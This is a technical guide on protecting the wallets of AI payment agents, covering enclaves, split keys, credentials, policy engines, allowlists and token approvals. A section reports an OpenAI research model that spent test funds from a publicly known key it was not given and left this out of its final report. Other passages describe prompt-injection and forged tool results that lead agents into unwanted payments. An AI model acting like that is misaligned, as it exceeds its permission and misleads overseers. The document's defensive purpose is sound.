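MetaMask's server wallet also keeps its keys in an enclave. The agent submits a request and receives a reference number while the wallet service evaluates it, and some requests wait for the owner's approval. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* describes a general design in which the agent holds a key that only identifies it, and a separate key controls the funds. In this design, only the enclave may verify the agent's key, apply the policy and decrypt the account key. If the policy engine ran on an ordinary server in front of the enclave, an intruder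 on that server could bypass it and send requests directly to the enclave. For Agent Wallet, MetaMask specifies only that its wallet service evaluates policies, so a careful owner would ask whether this happens inside the enclave.

### A key split among several parties

Multi-party computation lets several parties produce a signature together without any of them ever holding the whole key. Each party holds a share. The method is easiest to see in a Schnorr signature, the family to which Solana's signatures belong. Let *k* be the private key. To sign a message, the signer picks a one-time secret number *r* and computes

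*s* = *r* + *e* × *k*,

where *e* is a hash that depends on the message, the public key and a public value derived from *r*. All the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number. Now split the key so that *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ and give each party one share. Each party picks its own one-time secret, *r*₁ or *r*₂, and the two combine the matching public values so that both can compute *e*. The first party then computes *s*₁ = *r*₁ + *e* × *k*₁ and the second computes *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *e* × *k*₂. Adding the results gives

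*s*₁ + *s*₂ = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) + *e* × (*k*₁ + *k*₂) = *r* + *e* × *k*.

This is an ordinary signature under the whole key, although nobody has assembled that key. The one-time secrets prevent either party from working out the other's share. Real protocols add steps to stop either party from cheating. Ethereum's usual signatures need a more complicated exchange, because their formula divides by the one-time secret.

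When a key is split into two shares, both holders have to take part in signing, so either can check the payment and refuse. If the firm's server holds one share and a provider holds the other, a compromised agent that steals the server's share still has to satisfy the provider's policy. But if the provider co-signs whatever it receives, splitting the key doesn't limit payments. Losing either share would make signing impossible, so many systems create three shares and require any two. The owner might keep the third as a backup, but has to store it where the agent can't read it, because the agent could otherwise combine it with the server's share and sign without the provider.

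Splitting the key protects the owner mainly from a break-in or a dishonest employee at a single party. A compromised agent can still do at least as much as it could with an enclave enforcing the same policy. Some products combine split keys with an enclave. WaaP, a vendor of split-key wallets, claims in *Would You Trust an AI Agent With Your Private Key?* that its agents hold no share of the key. Each agent has an API key, a secret string that identifies it to the service. A policy engine inside an enclave checks every transaction the agent submits.

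### The credential the agent keeps

An agent that cannot read the private key needs a credential, such as an API key, a token or a login session, to identify itself to a remote signer. This credential becomes the main thing to protect. A thief who copies it can obtain signatures, but only for payments the policy allows, and the owner can cancel it without moving the money. Shutting down the agent does not stop the thief, who can use the credential from another machine.

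A thief who steals the agent's credential is confined to the policy only if every request made with that credential has to pass through the policy engine. Solana's guidance for Amazon's key management service is to give a program permission only to sign with one key and look up that key's details. This prevents the program from using other keys, but the service signs the bytes it receives without checking who they would pay. The policy engine should therefore hold the credential that permits signing, and the agent should have a different one that works only with the engine.

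The scope of a credential determines how many wallets a theft can affect. Coinbase's wallets for developers require an API key and a second credential called a Wallet Secret, and a single Wallet Secret gives access to all of a developer's accounts, according to Coinbase's *Welcome to Wallet API v2*. If the firm held its treasury and its agent wallet under the same Wallet Secret, a thief who stole the agent's credentials could also request payments from the 20,000 USDC treasury, and only the treasury's own policy could block them. The firm should keep the treasury under a separate credential that never reaches the agent's machine.

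Login methods can undo this separation. According to Base, the Agentic Wallets toolkit signs an agent in with a one-time code sent by email. The firm's agent reads invoices, and if they arrive in the same mailbox as the codes, the agent or an attacker controlling it can log in at any time. MetaMask stores session data in a file with restricted permissions, which keeps out other system accounts but not an agent running under the same account.

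An expiry date limits how long a stolen credential works. At the firm's cap of 100 USDC a day, a thief working with a listed vendor could take about 700 USDC with a credential that had a week left. The thief would empty the wallet within ten days, so a longer expiry adds no protection unless the owner refills the wallet. Expiry also achieves little if the agent can renew its own credential, so renewal should require the owner or a service outside the agent's control.

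Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. According to Coinbase's *Update wallet secret*, the owner generates a new secret in the company's web portal, and the old one stops working immediately. The Open Wallet Standard's *ows-lib 1.4.2* includes a command for revoking an agent's key, but a thief who has already copied the key file and stolen the token that decrypts it can still get the wallet's secret. The key's expiry date does not stop the thief either, because only the official software checks it. After a suspected theft, the owner of such a wallet should move the money to a new one.

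### A funded account the agent found for itself

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had paid from an account that nobody had given it. OpenAI had asked the model to update a crypto trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have practically no monetary value. Deploying a smart contract on Sepolia still requires a fee in those tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

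On 26 June, after failing to get free test tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses belonging to publicly known recovery phrases. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) recounts that the model found an address with enough tokens, paid the fees from it and completed the task. Its final report did not mention the spending, which OpenAI discovered only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

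The model's logged reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, considered whether spending from a publicly known key was ethical. The model concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned and the tokens valueless. The direct harm was slight, and the model did not break into anything, since anyone could have used the same key. One incident can't show how often models do this, or whether they would do it with real money. OpenAI was concerned that the model had substituted its judgment about harm for the account holder's permission.

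No policy on a wallet belonging to OpenAI would have blocked the payment, because the model never used such a wallet. A policy limits only the wallet it applies to, so an agent that finds another key can spend from that key's account without those limits. The firm's agent might find an old recovery phrase in a shared folder or a treasury key in a colleague's configuration file. The firm therefore has to keep every key it owns out of the agent's reach, including those unrelated to the agent's work.

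Restricting the agent's network access helps, because a signed transaction has no effect until someone broadcasts it. OpenAI has since added safeguards against live internet access in similar tests, along with monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets online. The firm running the wallet cannot cut its agent off completely, since the agent has to reach vendors. A network filter would not distinguish an x402 payment made with a stray key from an ordinary purchase, because the agent sends the payment only to the vendor's website. The payment would not appear in the agent wallet's transaction history either. To detect it, the firm would need its own logs of the commands the agent ran and the requests it sent, kept where the agent cannot edit them.

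## How a policy engine decides on a request

With the key out of its reach, the agent can pay only by sending a request to the policy engine. The engine can reach its decision to allow, hold or refuse the payment in this order:

```
decide(credential, bytes):
    agent   = authenticate(credential)       on failure: REFUSE
    tx      = decode(bytes)                  on failure: REFUSE
    effects = simulate(tx)                   on failure: REFUSE
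    if agent may not use tx.type:            REFUSE
    verdict = evaluate(rules, tx, effects)
    if verdict is REFUSE:                    REFUSE
    if verdict is HOLD:
        ask the owner                        no approval in time: REFUSE
    reserve(counters, tx.amount)             over a cap: REFUSE
    return permit(hash(tx), expiry, single-use number)
```

The policy engine uses the credential to determine which agent's rules apply. It decodes the request by reading the recipient, token and amount from the exact bytes that the signer would sign. It should not rely on the agent's description of the payment, because a compromised agent could describe a payment of 0.50 USDC and submit one of 500 USDC. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes an agent payment protocol in which the engine takes every value from the decoded payment and will not sign a bare hash, because a hash does not reveal the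 payment details.

Simulation shows effects that the fields do not, such as a contract that takes a second token from the wallet. Algithami calls for thorough validation and simulation before any irreversible step, though AESP's list of checks does not include simulation. A simulation describes the ledger at one moment, so if the owner approves a held request an hour later, the engine should simulate it again and reapply the rules.

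Checking a request takes little time compared with the agent's own work. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for an authorisation check, while the median test run took between 8 and 67 seconds, depending on the model.

### Three of the firm's requests

Suppose the firm's agent has spent 31.20 USDC today and requests a payment of 0.50 USDC for a company record. The engine recognises the agent's credential, decodes the request as a USDC payment to a listed vendor, and simulates the transaction to confirm that it would move only 0.50 USDC. The amount is below the limit of 5 USDC per payment. The engine raises the day's total to 31.70 USDC, which is below the daily cap of 100 USDC, and returns a permit, which instructs the signer to sign this one payment.

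The second request is a 700 USDC payment to a known contractor. The firm requires the engine to hold every contractor payment, so the engine shows the decoded payment to the owner, who confirms it and pays from the treasury. The agent wallet's signer receives no permit, and the day's total does not change. The 5 USDC limit must cover only the agent wallet, because if it covered every request, the engine would refuse the payment before the owner saw it. kova's *Policy Engine*, part of the manual for a wallet toolkit, warns of this interaction. But its sample policy limits each payment to 5 SOL, Solana's currency, and requires approval above 10 SOL, so the engine would refuse any payment large enough to need approval.

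The third request is a call to an unfamiliar contract. On Ethereum and Base, a call usually consists of a four-byte code that identifies a function, followed by the function's inputs. Without a description of the contract, the engine cannot tell whether the call is a purchase or an unlimited token approval, so it refuses the request and reserves nothing. Wang's protocol sends such requests to the owner instead, but the owner would see the same unreadable bytes and might approve them just so the work can continue. If the firm needs the contract, the owner can add its description through the terminal, and the agent can ask again.

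### Signing only what the engine approved

An agent could obtain a permit for a 0.50 USDC payment and then send the signer a different one. To prevent this, the engine computes a hash of the payment and puts it in the permit:

*h* = Hash(network, wallet, recipient, token, amount, invoice, payment number, expiry)

Changing any field changes *h*. The signer recomputes the hash from the bytes it received and compares it with the one in the permit. It also checks that the permit came from the engine, has not expired and has an unused number. It marks the number as used before releasing the signature.

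The engine and the signer must get the same hash from the same payment, so they must write it in the same format. If one writes 0.50 and the other writes 500,000 millionths, the hashes will differ and the signer will refuse a valid payment. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for verifying who authorised a transaction, fixes the format of decimals, timestamps and missing values, and the order of fields. It also requires a new decision and a new reservation after any material change to a payment, and a new approval if the policy requires one.

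An attacker can reuse a signed request until it expires, unless the system accepts each request only once. Fireblocks' *x402 agent*, which documents a payment agent from a company that provides wallets to businesses, describes this weakness. The agent's signed requests to Fireblocks stay valid for 55 seconds and do not name the server they are meant for. An attacker who redirected the agent's connection could copy a request and send it again within that time, so by default the agent connects only to Fireblocks' own domain.

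The single-use rule must also allow legitimate retries. If a vendor's server times out, the wallet should return the signature it already made instead of signing a second payment. A USDC authorisation of the kind x402 uses includes a number that the USDC contract accepts only once, so submitting the same signature twice cannot transfer the money twice.

The owner's approval of a held request needs the same binding. An early draft of *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, accepted an approval record on its own, even though the record identified the action only by a label the agent had chosen. The corrected version also requires the matching approval request and policy decision, and compares the approved inputs with those in the message.

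For later audits, *CATP* (2026) commits the policy and the exact action to a log before execution. Its receipts copy those entries rather than rebuilding them from a policy file that may have changed since. *CATP* acknowledges that a receipt cannot prove the machine performed the steps in that order.

### When no rule fits or two rules disagree

Under default deny, the engine refuses any request that no rule expressly permits. Fordefi's *best practices*, a guide for the wallet provider's customers, recommends this because a permissive default stops only what the owner remembered to prohibit. Bitnob's *Overview Of Policies* describes a permissive default, under which a payment goes through if no rule matches and the customer has set up no general approval group.

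Documented engines also differ in how they settle a conflict between rules.

| Engine | Order of checks | If rules disagree | If nothing permits the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo | Type of operation, then rules, then spending counters | A refusal at any stage ends the evaluation | Refuses types of operation outside the agent's grant |
| Fireblocks | Rules from top to bottom | The first matching rule decides | Refuses |
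| AESP | Eight checks for each policy | One policy that passes is enough | Asks the owner |
| kova | Rules in the order the developer lists them | The first refusal or hold ends the evaluation | Allows the payment if no rule objects |

Cobo's *Policy engine* describes an agent wallet from a custody company. The wallet's rules apply at three levels: all of a customer's wallets, one wallet, and one agent's grant. Each request ends in one of the three outcomes in the pseudocode. If the owner approves a held request, Cobo executes it automatically.

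When a policy engine applies the first rule that matches a request, putting the rules in the wrong order can weaken a limit. Fireblocks' *How Policies work* gives the example of one rule that requires one approval for payments of $1 million or more and another that requires two approvals for payments of $10 million or more. If the one-approval rule comes first, a $20 million payment needs only one approval. Fireblocks therefore tells customers to put stricter rules before looser ones, and limits per period before limits per payment.

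AESP's eight checks cover the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the function, the first payment, the remaining balance and the budgets for the day, week and month. The engine approves a request that passes any one policy, so the most permissive policy determines the outcome. If the firm had a vendor policy of 5 USDC and a forgotten emergency policy of 500 USDC to any address, the engine would approve a payment of 400 USDC to a stranger. Wang defends the design as a way of granting separate powers and leaves the owner responsible for any policy that is too broad. The first-payment check only tests whether the agent has ever paid under that policy, so after one approved payment it does not stop a payment to a new recipient.

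The firm can set the engine to approve a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule refuses it, with a hold taking precedence over a permission. The order of the rules then doesn't matter, and adding a restriction can never cause the engine to approve a payment it would have refused before.

Default deny can still leave recipients unrestricted. kova refuses to start without any rules, but its manual describes a rate limit and a spending limit as a common minimal set, and those two allow payments to any address. AESP treats an empty list of recipients as permission to pay anyone. The firm's agent may remove recipients, and under AESP's rule, removing the last one would open the wallet to every address. AESP therefore requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan to clear the list, but it would be simpler to have an empty list permit nobody.

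Fireblocks has a similar trap, where deleting an entire policy can allow transfers that the policy blocked. Customers cannot remove the final block-all rule, but Fireblocks also gives new customers default rules that allow transfers of any amount to any approved address. These defaults disappear when a customer writes other rules and come back when the customer deletes those rules.

### Payments that an engine cannot read

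For agents that pay over x402, Fireblocks recommends a separate account with a small balance, a cap of about 1 USDC per payment, an hourly or daily cap, a list of permitted recipients, and human approval for payments above a threshold. Any policy change should require two people. Fireblocks enforces these rules on its own servers, and the agent's code contains no spending limit.

To make an x402 payment, the agent signs a typed message, a format with a labelled field for each value. The signature is made off-chain and moves no money until someone submits it to the network. When a policy blocks such a payment, Fireblocks tells the customer to add a rule for typed messages, but it lists destination, amount and period limits as not applicable to those rules. According to this documentation, a customer could allow or block the agent's x402 signatures but could not cap them, so the account's balance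 would be the main hard limit.

An early-access Fireblocks feature narrows the gap by decoding typed messages for three trading platforms and checking their amounts and destinations. Customers can also require other fields to match a chosen value. This might restrict an x402 payment to one recipient, but the listed settings don't include a daily limit. Before relying on the recommended rules, the firm should test them by attempting a payment above its cap from a wallet with a small balance.

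Other providers handle typed messages differently. Dfns' *signing policies* states that typed messages have no fields its rules can extract, and suggests applying the signing policy only to wallets that need strict controls, which leaves other wallets exempt from it. Fordefi's *Set Policy Rules for Message Signatures* explains that Fordefi decodes Permit and Permit2, two common messages that grant token approvals, and checks each approval's recipient and dollar value.

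### Parallel requests and stored totals

Suppose the firm's agent has a daily cap of 100 USDC, has already spent 95, and sends twenty requests for 5 USDC at the same moment. If the engine reads the day's total for every request before it records any of them, it finds 5 USDC remaining each time and approves all twenty, bringing the day's spending to 195 USDC.

The engine must therefore check the total and reserve the amount as one step, with no other request in between. In AESP, the reservation becomes a permanent charge when the signature leaves the engine. The engine releases the reservation only if signing fails. Releasing it because the agent reports a failed payment would be unsafe, since the agent could still submit the signature. kova first tries all the rules on a temporary copy of the counters, then repeats the evaluation and updates the real ones, so a request that a later rule refuses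 does not count against the budget. kova also refuses the payment if any rule causes an error.

The rules and the stored total must also be kept where the agent cannot change them. Wang's protocol applies the same requirement to reservations and the freeze setting, and rules out browser storage that belongs to the agent's web page. The engine accepts a new policy or lifts a freeze only with the owner's signature.

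The stored data must also survive a restart. kova offers an in-memory store for development, which loses its data when the program stops. If the firm used it in production, an agent that could crash the wallet program would get its full daily cap back after each crash.

### What AESP tested and what it only proposes

AESP has an open-source implementation with 208 tests, which cover all eight checks and the rules for changing a policy. The tests show that the code behaves as its developer expected in the cases he chose, but they do not measure how many attacks the engine would stop.

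Wang proposes a larger evaluation but reports no results from it. It would use 1,500 artificial requests, including 1,000 attacks, and remove the checks one at a time to measure what each contributes. The targets are to block at least 90% of the attacks automatically, to block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate requests, and to add a median delay of less than 200 milliseconds.

The first target fits poorly with the published algorithm, which has only two results, approval and review. A request that fails every policy goes to the owner, so the engine blocks nothing by itself unless the owner has frozen the agent. The algorithm would also approve about 50 of the planned attacks, which are sequences of payments that each pass all eight checks. Wang warns that an attacker could use failing requests to trigger something like 50 reviews in half an hour, until the owner approves them without reading.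 AESP does not yet limit the rate of reviews.

### Payments that satisfy every rule and are still wrong

The main objection to policy engines is that they can approve payments that are of no use to the owner, because they check what a payment does and not why it is made. A web page could persuade the firm's agent to buy twenty useless records from a listed vendor at 4.99 USDC each, spending 99.80 USDC without breaking any of the firm's rules. In one configuration of Uchibeke's benchmark, 809 of 1,293 attack messages led all fourteen models to pay, and every payment went to the approved recipient.

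One option is to bind each payment to a document that states its purpose. Mao and colleagues describe authorisation as building on an earlier step that ties a payment to an intent, and Gong argues that an institution needs evidence of the mandate, budget, recipient and policy behind each agent payment. The firm's owner could sign a mandate to buy records on forty named companies, once each, for at most 0.60 USDC. The engine would put the mandate's hash into *h* and cross off each company once its record was bought. It would then refuse a second purchase of the same record, or any purchase at 4.99 USDC.

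The engine has to check the document itself because it can't rely on the agent's report that someone has checked it. In 103 of the attacks that Uchibeke replayed, the attacker had pasted in a forged result from the tool that verifies recipients. Those attacks produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments in the runs without a fixed-rule check.

Even a genuine document proves only what it states. x402 sellers can sign their payment terms, and Fireblocks' agent can require them to. The signature protects the price and the recipient but doesn't cover the address of the resource for sale, so it does not show what the firm is buying. An invoice's hash likewise proves only which invoice the owner approved. Mandates suit purchases that the owner can list in advance, so they are a poor fit for an agent that has to find out which data it needs.

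A second language model could judge such cases by comparing the decoded payment with the task. It should be able to refuse a payment or refer it to the owner, but never to permit one that the rules forbid. An attacker who fools it can then make only payments that the rules allow.

It is uncertain how many useless purchases a reviewing model would catch. Uchibeke had two models read the finished transcripts, and one identified 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden payments while the other identified 64.4%. They only had to decide whether a payment broke a stated rule, which is easier than deciding whether the firm needed the data. If the firm's reviewing model wrongly held 1% of its 1,800 monthly purchases (a hypothetical rate), the owner would get 18 requests a month on top of the existing seven. The firm could reasonably use such a model for contractor invoices and unusual purchases, and accept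 that some small, useless purchases will pass within the daily cap.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

Cobo's refusals include an error code, a reason and details such as the amount already spent, the limit and when the limit resets. An agent can use these to postpone a purchase or explain the delay. By default, kova removes amounts, limits and rule names from its refusals and keeps the full reason in a log for the owner, so that a hostile agent cannot work out the policy. It can also impose a minimum evaluation time, because the speed of a refusal might reveal which rule caused it.

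Details help an attacker, who could split a 10 USDC payment into two of 5 USDC after learning the limit. But hiding the limit only delays this. An attacker could find any limit below 100 USDC to the nearest cent in about 14 attempts by halving the range each time, and each attempt that passed would be a payment. The rules should be strict enough to work even when an attacker knows them.

For the firm, a short code is enough: recipient not listed, over a limit, unreadable, or waiting for the owner. The agent can act on any of these without seeing the totals. The engine should also alert the owner to repeated refusals. In one configuration, Uchibeke's policy forbade all payments but the prompt told the models to try. The 4,960 runs produced 9,385 refused calls, so models often tried again after a refusal.

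### Testing the engine with generated transactions

A handful of hand-written examples will miss combinations that nobody thought of. The firm can instead write a program that generates many thousands of requests and checks that certain statements hold for all of them:

- The signer never signs a payment to an unlisted recipient or one above 5 USDC.
- The signed total never exceeds the daily cap, even when fifty requests arrive together or the engine restarts halfway through.
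- Changing any field after approval makes the signer refuse, and so does using a permit twice.
- Adding a restriction never turns a refusal into a permission.
- A missing rule file, a damaged counter or a failed simulation leads to a refusal.

The generator should focus on edge cases, such as exactly 5 USDC, 5.000001 USDC, zero and negative amounts, and the same address in upper and lower case. It should also produce ordinary purchases, since an engine that refused everything would pass most of these tests. Uchibeke's corpus contains only attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how many legitimate payments the policy would block. Removing one check at a time, as Wang plans to do, shows whether any test fails when that check is missing. Recording which rules ever take effect would reveal an approval step that no payment can reach, like the one in kova's sample policy.

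Comparing two implementations of the same rules can find further errors. Uchibeke ran 100 cases through a local engine and the hosted service it copied, and the two agreed on all of them. They still differed, because the local engine required a confirmation code that the published policy did not enforce. If the cases were a random sample, 100 agreements would not rule out disagreement on up to about 3% of requests, so the firm should compare many thousands of cases.

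The last test checks whether the agent can bypass the engine. Wang states that AESP's guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions directly. The firm should therefore log in with the agent's account and credentials and try to get a payment signed without a permit, edit the rules, and edit the day's total. All three attempts should fail, and the firm should repeat them after every change to the machine or the software.

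## Allowlists of recipients, contracts and functions

The firm's engine lets the agent pay only listed vendors, so it has to find the payee's address in each transaction it decodes. When an Ethereum or Base transaction moves a token, the destination field contains the token contract's address, and the payee's address is in the call data. If the engine checks the wrong field against the list, it can permit payments to anyone.

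### What an allowlist can match

An allowlist can set conditions on six parts of a request:

- The chain. An ordinary account has the same address on Ethereum, Base and other compatible networks, but a contract's address on one network may hold different code, or none, on another.
- The token. Anyone can issue a token called USDC, so an entry should give the token contract's address instead of its name.
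- The called contract, which is the one the transaction calls directly.
- The function, such as a transfer, an approval or a swap.
- The arguments, which are the function's inputs, such as a payee and an amount.
- The final recipient, which is whoever has the money once the called contract, and any others it calls in turn, have finished.

Each allowlist entry should specify the contract, function and recipient together. If the firm kept separate lists of contracts (USDC and an exchange), functions (transfer and swap) and recipients (the vendors and the exchange), the agent could send USDC straight to the exchange's contract and satisfy all three lists, although nobody intended to allow it. The contract might have no way to return the money.

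Ripple's *Scoped wallet limits* describes a custody product whose limits once applied to everything a wallet did. A customer can now apply a limit only to a particular combination of user or API credential, counterparty and transaction type.

### One transfer, decoded

Suppose the owner confirms the 700 USDC contractor payment and the treasury sends it as an ordinary transfer. Leaving out the network fee and other housekeeping fields, the transaction contains this (with an invented payee):

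```
destination   address of the USDC contract
data          a9059cbb                                             function
              [24 zeros] 7b1e94d2036fa85c4e7d19b3f05a62c88d31e9f4  payee
              [56 zeros] 29b92700                                  amount
```

The function code `a9059cbb` is the start of a hash of the text "transfer(address,uint256)", as MetaMask's *Interact with ERC-20 tokens* shows. The amount, 29b92700, is hexadecimal for 700,000,000 millionths of a USDC, or 700 USDC. The blockchain explorer 3xpl shows the same layout in a real token transfer from 5 May 2025, with the function code followed by the payee's padded address.

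To steal this payment, an attacker only has to change the 40 digits of the payee's address. The transaction would still go to the USDC contract, so an allowlist that checks only the contract would permit it. Limiting the entry to the transfer function would block approvals but still allow payment to anyone. To restrict the payee, the entry must also check the function's first argument.

The meaning of an argument depends on the function. In a transfer, the first argument is the payee, but in an approval it is the spender, the address allowed to take tokens. If the firm's rule required the first argument of every USDC function to be a listed vendor, the agent could give any of those vendors standing permission to take all the USDC in the wallet.

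### Approvals let someone collect later

Exchanges and other contracts often need to take tokens from a wallet as part of a trade. To allow this, the wallet calls the token contract's approve function with a spender and an amount, which sets the spender's allowance. The spender can then call transferFrom to move the tokens. Under the ERC-20 token standard, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the spender may withdraw several times, up to the approved amount in total.

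The policy engine checks the approval but not the withdrawals, because the spender submits those to the network from its own account. The spender also decides where the tokens go. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on local copies of the code that runs on Base. With approvals for the exact price, the spender could send the money to itself in all 300 randomly generated payments. It could also collect after the purchase had expired. With unlimited approvals, it could take more than the price and withdraw again 30 days later.

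The same team wrote the predictions and the attacks, and all 300 trials of each attack gave the same result. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the contracts permit, but it doesn't show how often spenders abuse an approval.

An unlimited approval also covers money that arrives later. If the firm's agent granted one to a contract that an attacker later took over, the attacker could take the 1,000 USDC in the agent wallet and then each refill. Freezing the wallet would not help, because a freeze only stops the wallet from signing. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) reported that websites often made unlimited approval the default, and it advised users to approve only the amount they need for the next step.

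To revoke an approval, the wallet calls approve again with the same spender and an amount of zero, which overwrites the old allowance. The revocation works only if the network processes it before the spender withdraws. The firm can safely let its agent revoke approvals on its own if the engine checks that the amount is exactly zero, because a revocation can only reduce what others may take. For a wallet with a long history, it may be easier to move the money to a new address, which starts with no approvals.

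The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20* would prevent leftover approvals by adding a kind of approval that works only within the transaction that grants it. Token contracts would have to add the new function before wallets could use it.

### Signed messages that someone else submits

An approval can also start as an off-chain signature. Lundfall (2020) proposed the Permit message for this purpose in *ERC-2612*. It names the owner, the spender, an amount, a number that prevents reuse and a deadline. The wallet signs it without sending a transaction or paying a fee. Anyone who holds the signature can submit it to the token contract before the deadline, and the contract then sets the allowance.

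The deadline limits when someone can submit the Permit, but the resulting allowance has no expiry. You et al. submitted permits before the deadline and withdrew the money after it, which worked in all 300 trials. An engine that checks only transactions would miss the whole sequence, because the wallet never sends one.

Permit2, a contract from the exchange developer Uniswap, supports similar messages for tokens without a Permit function. The wallet first approves the Permit2 contract, usually for an unlimited amount, and later signs a message for each payment. In the basic version of these messages, the spender again chooses the recipient. An owner who lists Permit2 as an approved spender should therefore expect that any later Permit2 signature could move money.

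The signatures that x402 normally uses are safer in this respect because they cover the payee and the exact amount. The table compares these authorisations, based on the analysis by You et al.

| Authorisation | Who chooses the payee | What it can move | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for an exact amount | The spender | That amount, in one or more withdrawals | When the spender has used it up or the owner revokes it |
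| Unlimited approval | The spender | The whole balance, including later deposits | When the owner revokes it |
| Permit | The spender | The signed amount, in one or more withdrawals | As for an approval, once someone has submitted it |
| Permit2 transfer, plain version | The spender | Up to the signed amount, once | At the deadline |
| x402 payment on USDC | The wallet that signs | The exact amount, once | At the signed expiry time |

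Anyone who obtains an x402 signature can usually submit it. You et al. sampled 26,653 signed USDC payments settled on Base between May and November 2026 and found that this was true of 98.7% of them. A thief cannot redirect the money but can settle the payment before the vendor does, which may make the vendor's own attempt fail even though the firm has paid. The thief can also wait and submit the signature later.

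If the owner removes a vendor from the allowlist at noon, a payment to that vendor signed at 11:59 can still settle until it expires. In the sample, the typical payment had 296 seconds left when it settled, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. The engine should therefore refuse signatures that are valid for more than a few minutes. The wallet can also cancel a USDC authorisation if the cancellation reaches the ledger before the payment does.

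### Circle's two kinds of address rule

Circle, the issuer of USDC, also provides agent wallets, which have separate rules for contracts and recipients. According to Circle's documentation, a contract rule checks which contract the agent calls but not the spender in an approval, so listing the USDC contract permits approvals to any spender. A recipient rule checks the payee of a transfer and, for approvals of USDC and its euro equivalent EURC, the spender.

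Circle recommends a transfer limit and a contract allowlist as the basic setup. This setup does not restrict whom the agent can pay, because plain transfers work even if the USDC contract is not on the allowlist. To restrict recipients, the owner would have to add a recipient allowlist. The owner could also leave the USDC contract off the contract allowlist, which would block new USDC approvals made through Circle and the swaps and deposits that depend on them.

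Neither rule revokes an approval that already exists. Circle's policies check only requests that pass through Circle, and a spender can use an existing allowance without going through Circle. An owner who turns on these rules after months of trading should first look for old approvals and set them to zero.

Each list applies to only one blockchain, so the owner has to repeat it on every network the agent uses. To edit a list, the owner resets the rules for that network and then enters the ones to keep. The owner should pause the agent until the new rules are in place. The policies do not work on test networks, so the firm would have to test them with a small amount of real money.

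### Gaps inside a permitted contract

Some contracts send money to whichever address the caller names. An exchange contract's swap function, for example, may take the address that receives the purchased tokens as an argument. An attacker could make the firm's agent swap USDC from the firm's wallet on a listed exchange and send the purchased ETH to the attacker. For swaps, the engine should require the recipient argument to be the firm's own wallet.

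The engine should also restrict which tokens the agent may buy and set a minimum amount to receive. Otherwise an attacker could issue a worthless token and get the agent to buy it at an inflated price, even if the recipient argument is correct. Simulation helps by showing whether the expected token would reach the wallet.

Forwarding contracts raise the same problem for ordinary purchases. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol uses a contract that receives the signed payment and passes the money to the merchant. The contract can check the order and the facilitator, but the payee field then contains the contract's address. When You et al. tried a similar forwarding contract of their own, the approval screen in the MetaMask wallet showed the contract but not the merchant.

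If the firm listed such a contract as a vendor, the agent could pay any merchant that uses it. A better entry would also require the payment terms. The signed message contains a hash of those terms, so the engine can recompute the hash to verify the terms, then check that the merchant is on the list. Only 0.5% of the payments in the Base sample went through Coinbase's protocol, so the firm loses little by leaving the contract off the list for now.

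Other functions accept a bundle of calls as one argument. The outer function might be on the allowlist while a call inside the bundle approves an attacker. The engine should unpack the bundle, including any bundles nested inside it, and test each call as if the agent had submitted it alone. If it cannot decode one of the calls, it should refuse the whole bundle. An owner whose agent doesn't need bundles can leave these functions off the allowlist.

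A contract's behaviour can also change after the owner has listed it. Contract code normally stays fixed, so developers who want to issue updates often put a small contract called a proxy at the public address. The proxy passes each call to a second contract that contains the working code. An administrator can point the proxy at a different contract, which can completely change what the listed address does.

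For a replaceable contract, the engine can record a hash of the working code when the owner approves the entry and refuse calls if the hash changes. It has to hash the contract that the proxy forwards calls to, since the proxy's own code does not change. The administrator could still replace the code in the short time between the engine approving a call and the network running it. A smart account can repeat some checks when the call runs.

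Circle can also replace the code of the USDC contract. The firm could pin that code too, but a routine update would then stop all purchases until the owner reviewed it. Since anyone holding USDC already relies on Circle, the firm might reasonably accept updates to USDC and apply the code check to every other contract.

### Look-alike addresses

Few people read all 40 digits of an address, and wallets often display only the beginning and the end. Address poisoning exploits this. An attacker watches for a payment, generates an address with the same first and last digits as the payee's, and places it in the payer's transaction history, hoping the payer will later copy it by mistake.

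In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) found about 270 million address poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain between July 2022 and June 2024. Attackers received 6,633 payments worth at least $83.8 million. About one attempt in 41,000 succeeded, with an average loss of about $12,600. Each attempt cost the attacker about a dollar on Ethereum and about a cent on Binance Smart Chain.

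The researchers looked only for attacks on senders of the main dollar stablecoins in the 20 minutes or so after each payment, so the true totals are probably higher. Most victims were presumably people using ordinary wallet software. The study doesn't show whether a language model would be better or worse than people at telling two addresses apart, but an agent that looks for a contractor's address in its payment history is exposed to the same trick.

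An allowlist that compares every digit will refuse a look-alike address, but someone could add the look-alike to the list by mistake. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which the victim sent 0.05 ETH to the intended address, possibly as a test. Within minutes the attacker had planted an address with the same first four and last six digits. About an hour later the victim sent around 70 million dollars in tokenised Bitcoin to the planted address. A test payment can confirm that an address works, but attackers can also use it to see which address to imitate.

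The history can also show payments the wallet never made. Many token contracts let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from someone else's account, because moving nothing requires no allowance. Tsuchiya and colleagues explain that attackers use this to make it look as if the victim has already paid the false address. A wallet that automatically trusted every address in its history could therefore add the attacker's address to its allowlist. The engine should instead rely on its own record of payments it approved.

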